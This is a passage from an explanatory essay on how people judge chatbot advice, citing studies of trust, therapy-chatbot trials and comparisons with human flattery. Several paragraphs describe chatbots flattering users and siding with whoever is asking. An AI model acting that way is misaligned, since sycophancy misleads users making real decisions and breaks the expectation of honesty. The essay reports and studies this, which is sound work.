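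In a second study, some participants first received absurd advice from a chatbot, such as using daily interpretive dance to deal with lazy colleagues. They were still as likely to follow its later, sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma as people who had seen only good advice. In a third study, people found advice with good reasons no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though obviously bad reasons may have put them off. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

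People treat human advisers this way too. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, found that giving reasons didn't make people more likely to accept moral advice from either a chatbot or a human adviser. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted a supposed human more than an AI, but flattery from either influenced them equally. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves as AI may therefore make users rate the advice more sceptically without making them less likely to act on it.

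### When chatbots help

For people who have nobody to ask, the alternative to a chatbot may be a long waiting list or a night alone, so comparing the chatbot with an attentive therapist would underrate its value to them. Wenger and colleagues mention other advantages, such as that a chatbot is available anywhere and does not tire of listening.

Controlled trials of therapy chatbots have found benefits. In 2017 Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported a trial of Woebot, which Huq mentions, with 70 students. After two weeks, students who used Woebot had fewer symptoms of depression than students who received an e-book about depression. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported a trial of Therabot, a chatbot based on a language model, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression who used it for four weeks, symptoms fell by about 51% on average, more than in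 a group waiting for access.

Both trials were short, and a waiting list is an easy comparison because even friendly attention from a person might have helped. The Therabot team designed its chatbot for treatment and checked its messages for safety, so the results may not apply to a general chatbot that nobody monitors.

Talking may help even when the listener is a machine. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites a study in which people benefited from sharing their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. AI can also support human helpers. In a randomised trial described in *Human 2.0?*, people answering requests for emotional support wrote with more empathy when an AI system suggested improvements. The gain was largest for those who found empathy difficult, and the person in distress still had a human to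 talk to.

A helpful chatbot also doesn't have to agree with its user. Landes and colleagues cite research by Thomas Costello and colleagues, who had people talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The chatbot could presumably be polite without giving in, and Ibrahim and colleagues hope to achieve this by training models on honest disagreement from skilled therapists.

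### People flatter too

Humans also flatter each other and pretend to care. Friends tell white lies, salespeople compliment their customers, and airlines train cabin crew to smile at passengers they dislike. A patient who trusts a charming doctor over a gruff one may be making the same mistake as someone who trusts a warm chatbot. If the charm comes from training in bedside manner, patients can learn little from it about how well either doctor diagnoses illness.

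A person's kindness can still be better evidence of goodwill than a chatbot's, because it often means giving something up. A friend who listens for an evening could have spent it on something else, and one who risks a quarrel by disagreeing probably has a reason. Friends may also have to live with the results of their advice. But a sincerely sympathetic friend can still give bad advice, so people making serious decisions need to check the advice itself.

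Part of that check is easy with a chatbot. A user can describe a dispute in one conversation as herself and in another as the person she quarrelled with, using the same facts. If the chatbot sides with whichever person she is speaking as, its approval depends on who is asking. A verdict that stays the same may still be wrong, but it probably isn't flattery.
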